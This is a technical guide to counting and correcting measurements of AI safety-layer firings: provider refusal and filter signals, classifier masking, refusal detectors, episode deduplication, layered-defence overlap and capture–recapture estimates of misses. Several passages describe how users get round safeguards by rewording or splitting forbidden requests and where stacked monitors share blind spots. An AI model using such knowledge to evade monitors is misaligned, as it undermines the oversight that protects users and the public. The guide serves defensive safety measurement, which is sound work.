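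OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error can mean that one request looked suspicious, or that OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access because of earlier requests. Suppose a deployer has 10,000 users and does not send OpenAI a separate identifier for each. If one user's activity passes OpenAI's threshold, OpenAI may suspend the deployer's whole organisation, and every user's harmless questions will then return the same error. The deployer should log when a suspension starts and ends, and exclude errors during it from the count of firings. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, single suspicious requests can also trigger the error, so the code alone does not show which case applies.

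OpenAI has a separate content type for refusals, but a deployer should check it against stored text before relying on it, because a model can decline in an ordinary paragraph, or answer one half of a request and decline the other. OpenAI's response also includes which cyber access programme applied. The event record should include this too, since the same prompt may be allowed for one account and forbidden for another.

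Azure returns the most detail. For both the prompt and the reply, it reports a severity from "safe" to "high" for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and separately reports whether the filter removed the content. A deployer can therefore store the verdict and the action without guessing.

When Gemini's configurable filters are off, the interface neither blocks replies nor returns scores. A log with no firings from these filters may therefore only mean that nobody turned them on. Google Cloud gives "off" as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but Google's instructions for direct web requests give the default as blocking at medium and above, so a deployer should set the threshold explicitly and record it. Google does not update the configurable filter for a model version it has already released, so the model version also identifies the filter's version.

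Amazon's figures are totals, so they are hard to convert into demands. AWS divides interventions by input or output, policy type and guardrail version, but not by conversation. Forty interventions on inputs and 30 on outputs could come from 70 conversations or from one persistent user. The totals also include checks unrelated to preventing harm, such as whether an answer is grounded in its source material. Azure's optional filters for copyrighted text and Gemini's filters for recitation raise the same problem. An analyst should remove these categories before using the figures. Any further analysis requires request-level logs.

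### What only the developer sees

Some events never reach the deployer's log. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk levels on its own servers, and the deployer finds out through an error and a warning email after its traffic repeatedly reaches a high level. OpenAI may also delay a streamed reply while it runs extra checks. If the reply fails, no text appears. If it passes, the deployer sees only a slow start, which looks the same as a delay caused by a busy server.

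Anthropic's refusal record gives a category and an explanation but no score, so a deployer can't tell a borderline request from a blatant one or work out how many more requests a stricter threshold would stop.

The deployer knows who its users are and which requests its own filters blocked before they left its servers. The developer may see only one account for thousands of people. OpenAI asks deployers to close part of this gap by sending a stable identifier for each user, preferably a hash of an email address or internal name. The identifier does not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so a deployer has to send the same value to each one, or the same person will look like several.

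A count from either side is therefore partial. A deployer should say that its figure counts the stops visible to its application, and a developer should say whether its figure includes filters that customers run. If the provider keeps no data, only the deployer can label conversations afterward.

### Masking

A blocked prompt never reaches the model, so adding an input classifier lowers the model's refusal count even though the model has not changed. According to Google Cloud's documentation, when a filter blocks the prompt, the field that would hold the model's reply does not exist.

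Suppose users send 1,000 forbidden requests a month, and the developer adds an input classifier to a stack that previously relied on the model's refusals:

| | Forbidden requests | Model would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocks** | 800 | 790 |
| **Classifier lets through** | 200 | 110 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 900 |

The log contains 900 model refusals before the change and 110 after it, a fall of 88%. Dividing by the number of requests that reached the model does not correct for the change, because the model's refusal rate on forbidden requests also falls, from 90% to 55%. The classifier now removes the blatant requests, which the model refused more reliably, and leaves the disguised ones. Someone comparing the two months could reasonably but wrongly conclude that a model update had made the model worse at refusing.

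The record should therefore show "not reached" for the model on those 800 requests, to prevent a false reading. Shadow mode and replay can supply the missing verdicts.

In shadow mode the classifier lets every request through, so the model responds to all of them. Azure offers this for its optional filters as "annotate" mode, in which a record can show an attack as detected but not filtered. Gemini has a setting that returns scores without blocking, though Google restricts who can use it. Because forbidden requests reach the model, some users may receive a harmful answer. Shadow mode is suitable for a new classifier while the old one still blocks, but it would be reckless to turn off blocking on the only classifier guarding against weapons requests just to collect better data.

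Replay avoids that risk. The developer later sends stored prompts that the classifier blocked to the model in a closed environment and records whether it refuses. In the example, replaying a random 200 of the 800 blocked prompts might produce 198 refusals, or 99%. At that rate, the model would refuse about 792 of the 800, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 770 to 800. Adding the 110 refusals in live traffic gives about 900, the same as before the change.

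A replay has to match the original conditions as closely as possible, including the model version, system prompt, earlier turns and available tools. Output varies between runs, so a model may refuse a borderline prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Running each prompt several times gives a refusal probability instead of a single verdict. An agent's later steps depend on what its tools returned at the time, so replay works best for the step at which the classifier intervened.

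A deployer can replay prompts that its own filter blocked, but a prompt that the provider's classifier stopped will usually go through the same classifier again. Only the developer can run the model without that classifier.

Some systems produce a few unmasked verdicts by accident. In the speculative generation mode of NVIDIA's library, the model starts answering without waiting for the input check, and the library records which finished first. If the answer finished first and the check then rejected the request, the model's verdict exists even though the user never received it. A refusal rate computed from these cases would probably be too high, because short answers finish sooner and refusals are often short.

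### Finding refusals in stored text

For requests that reached the model, somebody has to separate the refusals from the other replies. A refusal detector is a program that classifies a reply as a refusal or not, preferably using the request as well.

The simplest kind of refusal detector searches replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that". It is fast and takes little compute, and anyone can check why it flagged a reply. But it also flags replies that aren't refusals, such as "I can't find your order", a story in which a character refuses to open a door, or an explanation that the model has no internet access. It misses refusals in languages its list doesn't cover, and polite ones that change the subject. Developers can add phrases, but a new model version may word its refusals differently, and the measured refusal rate will then fall until someone updates the list.

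A classifier trained on labelled replies handles varied wording better. A general language model acting as a judge can also take the request into account, which is often necessary because the same reply, such as "Here is some general information about locks", can fully answer one question and refuse another. The judge costs more per reply. It may also decline to read dangerous text, or a provider's classifier may block the request sent to the judge. The developer should log those cases as missing verdicts, since counting them as refusals would inflate the refusal rate most in the most dangerous categories.

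The refusal detector should run only after the program has read the stop code, and only on replies that contain text, because replies can be empty for other reasons. Gemini removes the text when a filter blocks a reply, so an empty reply can be a classifier stop. Claude sometimes returns an empty reply because it treats its turn as complete, typically after a tool result, and Anthropic considers this a formatting problem for the programmer to fix. A detector that counted every empty reply as a refusal would miscount both cases.

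Partial refusals are harder to classify. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe completions and reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training the model to refuse, so fewer outright refusals may accompany better safety. A yes-or-no detector has to label such replies as refusals or not, and sensible reviewers may disagree about which label is right.

Labeling each reply as a full refusal, a partial refusal or no refusal works better. A refusal is partial if the model supplied some of what the user asked for and withheld the rest because of a policy. Anything the model left out because it lacked the knowledge or a tool does not count as withheld. The developer can then publish separate counts of full and partial refusals. Neither count is the number of demands, since some refusals are false alarms.

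Sensitivity and specificity are more useful than overall accuracy for choosing a refusal detector. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of other replies that it leaves unflagged. Accuracy can mislead when refusals are rare. If models refuse 1% of requests, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the model's wording and the mix of requests, so figures from a public benchmark may not hold for a customer-service bot, and a developer has to measure them on its own traffic.

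### Correcting the detector's count

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and the Rogan–Gladen correction they use for this works equally well for refusals. Let *r* be the true refusal rate and *f* the share of replies that the detector flags. Flagged replies come from two sources:

*f* = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity)

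The first term is the real refusals that the detector catches, and the second is the other replies that it flags by mistake. Collecting the terms that contain *r* gives

*f* = *r* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for *r* gives the correction:

*r* = (*f* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a refusal detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.94% of replies. The true refusal rate is (0.0194 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.99 − 1), which is 0.0094 ÷ 0.94, or 1.0%. In 100,000 replies there would be 1,000 refusals, of which the detector would catch 950. It would also wrongly flag 990 of the other 99,000 replies. Just over half of its 1,940 flags would be mistakes, even though it classifies 99% of ordinary replies correctly.

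The result depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | 0.47% |
| 99.0% | 1.00% |
| 99.5% | 1.52% |

Lowering the specificity by half a percentage point cuts the corrected rate by about half, and raising it by the same amount increases the rate by about half. Ordinary replies outnumber refusals by 99 to 1, so a small change in the share of them that the detector wrongly flags has a large effect on the total number of flags. Sensitivity matters much less: at 90% the corrected rate would be 1.06%, and at 100% it would be 0.95%. If the specificity were 98%, the formula would give a slightly negative rate, which is impossible, so at least one input would have to be wrong.

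Changes in the corrected rate over time are more reliable than its level. If the flagged rate rises from 1.94% to 2.41% the next month, the corrected rate rises by 0.0047 ÷ 0.94, or 0.50 percentage points. That figure is the same to two decimal places if the specificity is really 98.5% or 99.5%. This holds only while the detector's error rates stay constant, and they can change when a new model version declines differently or a new customer's users often hear "I can't find your order".

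The corrected refusal rate depends on whether partial refusals count as refusals. Suppose 100,000 replies contain 1,000 full refusals and 500 partial ones, and the detector flags 95% of the full refusals, 40% of the partial ones and 1% of everything else, for a total of 2,135 flagged replies. If only full refusals count, the detector's sensitivity is 95%, its specificity is about 98.8%, and the corrected rate is 1.0%. If partial refusals count too, the sensitivity is about 76.7%, the specificity is 99%, and the corrected rate is 1.5%. Each rate is correct for its definition. But if one team measured sensitivity with partial refusals included and another measured specificity with them excluded, the formula would give about 1.24%, which is wrong under either definition.

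### How many replies to label by hand

Sensitivity and specificity come from replies that people have labelled, and the number of labels determines how far anyone can trust the corrected rate. To measure a specificity near 99% to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

*n* = 1.96² × 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ *d*²

ordinary replies. For a margin of half a percentage point, this gives about 1,500, which still leaves the true refusal rate anywhere from roughly 0.5% to 1.5%. For a margin of a tenth of a point, it gives about 38,000.

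Measuring sensitivity takes fewer labels. About 75 real refusals are enough to measure a sensitivity of 95% to within five points, which is adequate because the result depends only weakly on sensitivity. The refusals need to come from a sample that includes replies the detector didn't flag, because otherwise its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. At a 1% refusal rate, finding 75 refusals in a random sample means reading about 7,500 replies.

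A developer that read 38,000 random replies could measure the refusal rate to within a tenth of a percentage point without any detector. The correction therefore saves work only if the developer can reuse the same specificity estimate for several months, or across many products with similar traffic.

Dividing the labels between flagged and unflagged replies is cheaper. In the original example, the detector flags 1.94% of replies and about 49% of those are real refusals. Among the other 98.06%, about 0.05% are refusals that it missed. The true rate is the weighted sum:

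1.94% × 0.49 + 98.06% × 0.0005 ≈ 1.0%

If reviewers read 1,000 flagged replies and 5,000 unflagged ones, both chosen at random, the 95% margin of error is about 0.09 percentage points. That is slightly smaller than the margin from 38,000 labels in the other design, and it takes about a sixth of the reading. The margin is approximate because 5,000 unflagged replies would contain only two or three missed refusals, and one more or fewer would move the estimate by about 0.02 points.

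About 6,000 labels is therefore a sensible minimum for one headline refusal rate near 1%. A developer that wants equally precise rates for separate languages or products needs a sample of about that size for each, and measuring a rarer kind of refusal takes more unflagged replies. The labels also have to be accurate. If reviewers wrongly mark one ordinary reply in 200 as a refusal, they add half a percentage point to the rate, and labeling more replies will not remove that error. It is worth measuring how often two reviewers agree on a few hundred replies before paying for the other several thousand.

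## Counting one demand once across layers, turns and retries

A log with a row for every layer records many demands in several rows, and users and software add more rows by repeating requests. An analyst has to decide which rows belong to the same demand before adding anything up.

### One chat, four totals

Suppose a user asks an assistant for ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files for money, and keeps trying after the model refuses:

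| Time | Event | Firings |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The user asks for the program, and the model refuses | 1 |
| 14:04 | The user rewords the request as homework, and the input classifier blocks it | 1 |
| 14:05 | The user resends the same message, and the input classifier blocks it again | 1 |
| 15:05 | The user asks for a "backup tool" that does the same thing. A first-stage classifier escalates the exchange, and the second stage stops the answer | 2 |
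| Next day | A reviewer opens the flagged case and agrees that the request was forbidden | 1 |

The log contains six firings, but the stack stopped only four requests. An episode is a run of related firings by one user that ends after a stated period without another. If that period is 30 minutes, this chat contains two episodes, one from 14:00 to 14:05 and one at 15:05. The review belongs to the 15:05 episode because it concerns that request. A program that grouped rows by when they entered the log would wrongly count the review as a third episode.

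| Rule | Total | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firings** | 6 | Measuring the workload of each layer | Changes with the design of the stack |
| **Stopped requests** | 4 | Showing how often users met a safeguard | Retries inflate it |
| **Episodes** | 2 | Estimating how often someone tries to get harmful help | Depends on the quiet period |
| **Conversations** | 1 | Rough counts from logs without user identifiers | Depends on how the application divides chats |

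Firings are the right measure of workload because each one takes computing time or someone's attention. Plant managers use alarm counts to measure operators' workload. Dunn and Sands, in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, consider fewer than six alarms an hour per operator very likely acceptable and about 12 the most an operator can manage. An operator has to deal with every alarm, including repeats, so removing duplicates would hide part of the load.

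Counting conversations is easy but unreliable. It overcounts attempts when a user opens a new chat after every refusal, and undercounts them when an application keeps one ongoing thread for each customer, since that thread counts once even if it holds a year of attempts.

The failure rate depends heavily on whether one demand is a request or an episode. Suppose a stack stops 95% of forbidden requests, and a user tries 20 wordings of the same request. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A developer could truthfully publish a probability of failure on demand of 0.05 per request or 0.64 per episode. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that blocks one wording will often block the next, so the per-episode figure would probably be lower, though still well above 0.05 if some rewordings work.

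Episodes are a better unit than requests for a headline count of demands, because counting requests makes one persistent user look like many users. The number of forbidden requests should appear beside the episode count, since each request is another chance for the stack to fail.

### Two harms in one chat, and one project in several

An AI developer should also split episodes by harm category. If the same user asks at 14:10 how to grow a dangerous bacterium, that request should count as a third episode, because it seeks a different kind of harm from the ransomware and different safeguards may have had to respond. Grouping by time alone would put the two in the same episode and leave the count at two. Plant engineers also define safety functions hazard by hazard, as Kenexis explains, even when several functions share a sensor or a valve.

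The category should come from a reviewer's label, because the layers don't label requests consistently. The model's refusal at 14:00 is ordinary text with no category, while the blocks that follow carry the label "cyber". A program that grouped rows by their logged category would separate the refusal from the blocks and count an extra episode.

A single request can also involve two harms, such as a request for malware to disable a laboratory's safety controls and release a pathogen. CCPS's severity scoring is a sensible precedent, since a serious plant event can receive points in as many as five consequence categories, such as injury and direct cost, but still counts as one event. The request should likewise count once in the total and appear under both harm categories, with a note that the categories add up to more than the total.

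Suppose the user splits the ransomware into five parts and asks for each in a separate chat. If all five requests arrive within an hour, with no gap longer than 30 minutes, they form one episode, because the rule groups requests by user, not by chat. If they arrive on five different days, they form five episodes. Five is a defensible count of demands, since the stack had to act on five occasions, but it would be a misleading count of criminal projects. A developer that investigates such cases can publish the number of linked projects separately.

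The hardest case is a project in which every request is harmless by itself. All four rules then give a count of zero demands, however dangerous the finished product is. If a reviewer concludes that the combined answers break the policy, the developer should count one demand and date it to the answer that completed the forbidden material.

Grouping by user also depends on the identifiers in the log. If a deployer sends all its customers' traffic under one account, the provider's log may contain one episode that never closes. A person who uses several accounts can cause the opposite error, in which one episode is counted as several.

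### Choosing the quiet period

The worked chat counts as two episodes if the quiet period is 30 minutes, three if it is three minutes and one if it is two hours. No general principle makes 30 minutes correct. A developer can have reviewers read a few hundred pairs of successive forbidden requests and judge whether each pair belongs to the same attempt, then choose the period that best matches their judgments. The developer should publish the period and show how the total changes when it is halved or doubled.

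Process plants use a similar rule for chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly in a short time, as can happen when a tank's level hovers around the alarm's set point. Dunn and Sands have both chaired the committee behind ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm standard. They describe chatter as the same alarm sounding twice within an interval, often 60 seconds. They call an unbroken run of these alarms a cluster and record its size. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the international standard adapted from ISA-18.2, also includes chattering alarms among its performance measures.

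Engineers can prevent chatter with an off-delay, which keeps an alarm active until the reading has been normal for a set time. According to Dunn and Sands, an off-delay of 60 seconds turns a full cluster into a single alarm. The quiet period of an episode works the same way, keeping the episode open until the user has made no forbidden request for 30 minutes.

An on-delay, which holds an alarm back until the abnormal reading has lasted for a set time, would be dangerous to copy because it removes brief events. Engineers call an alarm fleeting if it comes and goes quickly without rapidly repeating. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' institution, treats fleeting and chattering alarms together as a sign of faulty hardware or missing filters. In a chat, however, a single forbidden request may be the whole attack,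 so a developer should never discard an episode for being short.

Alarm engineers can also ignore repetition, since one alarm is enough to call the operator. But a user who repeats a request may be determined, and any retry may get through. Dunn and Sands mention plants with more than 100,000 chattering alarms a day, which they say become essentially one cluster. An attacker's script that sends a request every minute for a day would likewise be one episode, but a reader needs to know that it contained 1,440 requests, which a table of episode sizes would show.

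Fixed time slots are an alternative to a quiet period. Sharma and colleagues (2025) used them in *Constitutional Classifiers* to estimate how many hours testers had spent attacking an earlier Anthropic system. They divided time into equal slots, counted a tester as active in any slot with at least one query, and multiplied the number of active slots by the slot length. They calibrated the method with hours that testers reported in a survey, which they acknowledge may be too high.

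With half-hour slots, the day-long script counts as 48 units instead of one, which better reflects its scale. But the total depends on when the activity starts. The worked chat occupies two slots if it starts at 14:00 and three if it starts at 14:27, because the 14:30 boundary then separates the refusal from the blocks. Slots work for measuring hours of activity, but a quiet period is better for counting attempts.

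CCPS's rule against double counting applies to inspections. If inspectors find the wall of a vessel too thin at several points, they record one event. Readings on a pipe count as one event if they come from the same line, made of the same material and in the same service. A chat has no physical object to set the boundary of an event, so the developer has to group requests into demands by account, harm category and the time between requests.

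CCPS does not extend the inspection rule to demands, and it sets no quiet period between the valid signals it counts. This is reasonable in a plant, where staff normally have to restart the equipment before it can trip again. A chat user can retry within seconds, so the same rule would give far higher totals for the same number of attempts.

### Repeats that come from software

Some repeated refusals come from how the provider's system works. Claude's classifiers judge a request together with the earlier conversation, and Anthropic warns developers that refusals will continue unless the refused turn is removed or rephrased. Suppose a user makes one forbidden request and then asks nine harmless questions in the same chat. The application may log one refusal if it clears the refused turn, or ten if it keeps it.

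A developer should attach the nine extra refusals to the original demand and report them as carried-over refusals, which show how much harmless use one refusal disrupted. They are not new demands, since the user made no further forbidden request. They differ from ordinary false alarms because forbidden text was still present in the conversation.

Automatic retries create a similar problem. Bricken and colleagues explain that resubmitting a refused request to the same model triggers the block again because the refused content is still in the history. If an application retries three times, one click can produce four refusals. The input text is identical each time, so a program can find these retries by comparing messages and their arrival times. In the worked chat, the user chose to resend the request at 14:05, so that resend remains a separate request, though it belongs to the same episode.

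Fallback can add or remove refusals. When a developer names three substitute models, the original model and each substitute may decline, so one request can produce four refusals. The usage record labels the last attempt "fallback_message" whether or not that model answered. A program that doesn't also check the stop reason will count a refusal by the last model as a successful answer.

Anthropic advises developers to log one event for each refusal and another for each response that a fallback model serves, then watch the gap between the two counts. This is a good way to find parts of an application that lack a fallback. However, adding the two counts would count a request twice if one model refused it and another answered it.

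Routing later requests straight to the substitute can make one episode look like several. Suppose a user makes a forbidden request every 25 minutes from 14:00 to 16:30, and the routing lasts an hour after each refusal. The original model refuses at 14:00, 15:15 and 16:30, and the substitute handles the four requests in between. A program that separates episodes by the time between refusals finds gaps of 75 minutes and counts three episodes, while one that uses the time between forbidden requests correctly counts one.

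The routing is also best-effort, so the original model may run again at any time. Anthropic's system recognises a conversation by a code computed from its earlier messages, so a user who edits an early message will probably get a new refusal, while one who continues the conversation will not. The number of refusals therefore depends partly on how people use the chat window, so the developer needs the requests themselves to count episodes reliably.

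A single turn can also produce several refusals when an agent passes parts of a task to subagents, which are further model calls. Bricken and colleagues note that only the agent or subagent that received the refusal moves to the fallback model. The others stay on the original model, where each can produce its own refusal. If an agent divides a user's forbidden task among four subagents, that one demand may produce four refusals. But if a subagent starts something forbidden that the user did not ask for, that is a separate demand with a separate cause.

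### Removing duplicates in order

A developer can apply these decisions to the log in four steps:

1. Join all rows that concern the same request, including any later review.
2. Join the attempts that software made from one user instruction, such as automatic retries, fallback attempts and subagent calls.
3. Set aside requests that reviewers judge harmless, and report them as false alarms or carried-over refusals.
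4. Join the remaining requests if they come from the same user, fall in the same harm category and follow one another by less than 30 minutes.

In the worked chat, joining rows by request reduces six firings to four requests. The next two steps don't change the count, because a person sent every message and all of them were forbidden. Joining requests by time leaves two demands. The stack met both, since the user never received forbidden content. If one request in a demand had succeeded, that demand would count as failed, however many others the stack stopped.

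Misses need more care. Suppose reviewers read a random one in a hundred of the exchanges on which no layer fired, and find four forbidden requests that got through. Multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of 400 missed requests, but not 400 extra demands. For each find, the reviewers have to look at the user's other requests from the same period:

| Missed requests found in the sample | Episodes added to the total |
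|---|---|
| Two, each from an episode in which a layer also fired | 0 |
| One that was its user's only forbidden request | 100 |
| One from an episode of five missed requests with no firings | 20 |
| **Total** | **120** |

The two misses from episodes with firings don't add to the total, because those episodes are already counted, but they change the result from met to failed. The last miss represents 20 episodes instead of 100 because an episode with five missed requests has five chances to enter the sample. Without this adjustment, the total would overcount long attacks.

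### The same demands under different designs

The total number of firings can change even if the users and the quality of the safeguards stay the same. For example, suppose 1,000 demands consist of one request each. The model refuses 900, and a classifier catches 95% of the forbidden requests or replies it receives, whether or not the model would have refused them.

| Design | Model refusals | Classifier stops | Firings | Demands stopped |
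|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model, then classifier** | 900 | 95 | 995 | 995 |
| **Classifier, then model** | 45 | 950 | 995 | 995 |
| **Side by side** | 900 | 950 | 1,850 | 995 |

When the layers run in series, each demand produces at most one firing, but when they run side by side, 855 demands set off both layers. A developer that switched from series to side by side would report 86% more firings without stopping any additional demands.

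The serial totals follow from layer of protection analysis, a method that plant engineers use to estimate how often a hazard gets past every safeguard. Kenexis multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of failure of each layer. For any two neighbouring layers, this gives

demands on the next layer = demands on this layer × this layer's miss fraction

The model receives 1,000 demands and misses 10%, so the classifier receives 100. The classifier misses 5% of those, so five reach the user. Each layer fires once on each demand it doesn't pass on, so the firings in a series always add up to the original demands minus the final misses, here 1,000 − 5 = 995.

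Kenexis gives a layer credit only if it is independent of the others, specifically designed to prevent the hazard and likely to fail on no more than one demand in ten. It also calculates the result separately for each initiating event and adds the results. A developer who uses overall averages instead can get a badly wrong answer. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 demands concern malware and 200 concern biological weapons. The model misses 40 of the malware demands (5%) and 60 of the biological ones (30%), so its overall miss fraction is still 10%. If the classifier covers only biological weapons, it stops 57 of those 60 misses and none of the 40 for malware. As a result, 43 misses reach the user, rather than the five calculated from the averages.

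The formula also assumes that everything one layer misses goes to the next, which is often untrue of AI classifiers. *CT0* (2026), a paper on an AI model for cybersecurity, tests a fast classifier that passes a request to a slower judge only if its score falls in an uncertain range from 0.3 to 0.7. Of 300 harmful requests, the fast classifier alone caught 264 and the judge alone caught 289. By the serial formula, the combination should have missed about one (36 × 11 ÷ 300 ≈ 1.3), but it missed 21.

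One likely reason is that the fast classifier gave some harmful requests scores below 0.3, so the judge never received them. The classifier and the judge may also have failed on some of the same requests. The combination wrongly flagged 32 of 210 harmless requests, more than either the fast classifier (13) or the judge (30) alone. A developer should therefore measure the whole stack directly and use the formula only as a check.

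### A table of overlaps

A count without duplicates conceals which layers did the work, so the developer should publish a table of overlaps beside it. For the side-by-side design, the table would be:

| | Classifier fired | Classifier did not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model refused** | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| **Model did not refuse** | 95 | 5 (not in the log) | 100 |
| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

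Adding the three cells that the log contains gives 995 stopped demands, and adding the layers' own totals of 900 and 950 gives 1,850 firings. The table also shows how many demands each layer stopped alone. Without the classifier, another 95 forbidden requests would have got through. Three layers can fire in seven combinations and four layers in 15, so a developer with a large stack could list the common combinations and group the rest.

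The rows of the overlap table should be requests, even if the headline count uses episodes. In the first episode of the worked chat, the model refused one request and the input classifier blocked two others. A table by episode would show both layers firing together, although no single request triggered both. When layers run in series, a blocked request has no verdict from later layers, and the developer can get one only by running a layer in shadow mode or replaying stored requests.

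### Estimating what every layer missed

The overlap can be used to estimate the five demands that neither layer caught. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch another sample. The larger the share of that sample with tags, the smaller the population probably is. Researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in software.

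Here the model's refusals are the tags. The classifier fired on 855 of the 900 requests that the model refused, or 95%. If it also catches 95% of all forbidden requests, its 950 catches imply a total of 950 ÷ 0.95, or 1,000. The same calculation in one line, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, is

900 × 950 ÷ 855 = 1,000

The stack stopped 995 of these, so five got through. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) applies the method to a closer equivalent, in which two inspectors examine the same product and find some defects separately and some in common. It mainly develops estimates for cases where nobody recorded which defects both inspectors found, and these estimates need data from several items. Recording the shared findings should make the result more precise, according to the paper, so a developer that keeps only separate totals for each layer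 discards useful information.

The calculation must exclude false alarms. If the classifier also fires on 200 harmless requests that the model answers, its total rises to 1,150 but the overlap stays at 855. The estimate becomes about 1,211 demands, which would imply many misses that never happened.

A bigger problem is that the layers may have the same blind spots. Suppose the classifier still catches 95% of what the model refuses but only half of the 100 requests that the model misses. It now fires on 855 + 50 = 905 demands, and the estimate is

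900 × 905 ÷ 855 ≈ 953

The stack stopped 950 demands, so an estimated total of 953 implies about three misses, when there were actually 50. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% margin of three or four demands either way, so the estimate looks precise even though the interval excludes the true total of 1,000. A reader could not detect this mistake from the overlap table.

The size of the error depends on two catch rates. If the classifier catches a share *a* of the requests that the model refuses and a share *b* of those that it misses, the estimate is

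900 + 100 × *b* ÷ *a*

The estimate is correct only when *a* and *b* are equal. Disguised requests tend to be difficult for both layers, so *b* will usually be lower than *a*, and the estimate will be too low. If the classifier is particularly good at catching what the model misses, it will be too high.

A random sample of unflagged traffic could expose the error, but with only 50 misses among a million exchanges, a sample of 10,000 would contain none about 60% of the time. A more practical check is to collect forbidden prompts that the model is known to answer, from attack tests or past incidents, and measure the share of the resulting exchanges that the classifier catches. If it catches half, the 50 live requests that only the classifier stopped represent about 100 that the model missed, and the corrected total is 900 + 50 ÷ 0.5 = 1,000. If the true share is between 40% and 60%, the total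 is between about 983 and 1,025. The test prompts have to resemble the requests that the model misses in live use, which is hard to verify, but this range reflects the uncertainty better than a margin of three or four.

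## Choosing between requests, conversations, tokens and active users as the denominator

The number of demands grows with use, so a developer has to divide it by a measure of use before comparing months. Suppose a chat product had 400 demands last month, counted as episodes. Its 200,000 active users held 1 million conversations, made 10 million requests and used 200 billion tokens. The rate is 2 per 1,000 users, 0.4 per 1,000 conversations, 40 per million requests or 2 per billion tokens.

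All four rates are correct, but a change in usage can affect them differently. If the developer adds an agent that calls the model many times for each instruction, requests might triple to 30 million while the users and their intentions stay the same. The rate per request would fall by two-thirds, and the rate per user would not change.

### What each denominator measures

| Denominator | Question it answers | What inflates it without any change in risk | Who can measure it |
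|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests** | How often does a call to the model set off the stack? | Agent steps, automatic retries | Developer and deployer |
| **Conversations** | How likely is one sitting with the product to be affected? | Applications that open a new chat for every small task | Whoever runs the application |
| **Tokens** | How much text does a layer screen for each firing? | Long contexts, cached text, hidden reasoning | Mainly the developer |
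| **Active users** | How many people are affected in a given period? | Idle, duplicate and automated accounts | Whoever handles sign-in |

Requests are closest to what a layer does, since each one normally gets a verdict, but agents can inflate the count. A coding agent asked to fix one bug may call the model 50 times to read files and run tests, and all 50 calls enter the denominator. If the log records which agent made each call, a developer can report requests from people separately from those generated by software.

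Conversations are the natural unit when the harm appears only over several messages. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation, so a conversation can count as a demand even if none of its messages would alone. But a provider that sells access through an API often can't tell which calls belong together, because each call arrives with the earlier messages attached. The deployer usually knows, though where one conversation ends and the next begins depends on how it designed its product.

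Tokens are the least stable denominator of the four. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found an average of about 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens per exchange. At the later refusal rate of 50 per 100,000 exchanges, those averages give 25 refusals per billion tokens when counting both input and output, and about 820 per billion when counting only output. This 33-fold gap comes entirely from the choice of which tokens to count, though the rates themselves are only illustrative because the token averages and the refusal rate come from different models and periods.

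Input is long partly because chat applications resend the whole conversation with every request. If each turn adds *u* tokens from the user and *r* from the model, request number *k* carries

*ku* + (*k* − 1)*r*

input tokens. With 100 tokens from the user and 600 from the model per turn, a ten-turn conversation sends 32,500 input tokens, although the user typed only 1,000. A twenty-turn conversation sends 135,000. Doubling the length of the conversation roughly quadruples the input, so a product whose users chat for longer would appear safer per token.

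Token counts also depend on caching and hidden reasoning. A provider can store text that the model has already processed and reuse it on the next request, and a developer that leaves out cached text gets a much smaller denominator for the same conversation. Hidden reasoning, the text that a model writes before its answer and that users usually don't see, increases the denominator. A higher reasoning setting can multiply the output tokens for an identical question. If a developer uses tokens at all, it should count only text that the layer scored for the first time. The resulting rate is useful for planning how much computing a classifier will need, but it is a poor measure of how often people seek harmful help.

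A rate per active user needs a stated period. If 0.1% of users have a demand each week, the share over four weeks is 0.1% if they are the same users each week and 0.4% if they are different users each week. "Active" should mean that the account sent at least one request that a layer screened, which excludes idle accounts. Duplicate accounts are harder to exclude, and an attacker who opens a new account after every suspension adds to both the numerator and the denominator.

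### Counting only traffic that the layer screened

A layer's denominator should include only the traffic it screened, because it could not have fired on anything else. Hospitals do the same when they divide catheter infections by the number of days patients had a catheter in place.

The two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Its second stage received only the 5.5% of traffic that the first stage escalated, so it flagged 0.05 ÷ 5.5, or about 0.9%, of what it screened. All traffic is the right denominator for the whole system, since the first stage screened everything, but using 0.05% as the second stage's rate would understate that rate by a factor of about 18.

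The screened traffic can also differ by harm category. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of users. It also planned a programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones. Those researchers' requests belong in the denominator for cybersecurity firings but not for biology firings. If a developer counted them in both, its biology firing rate would fall as more researchers joined the programme.

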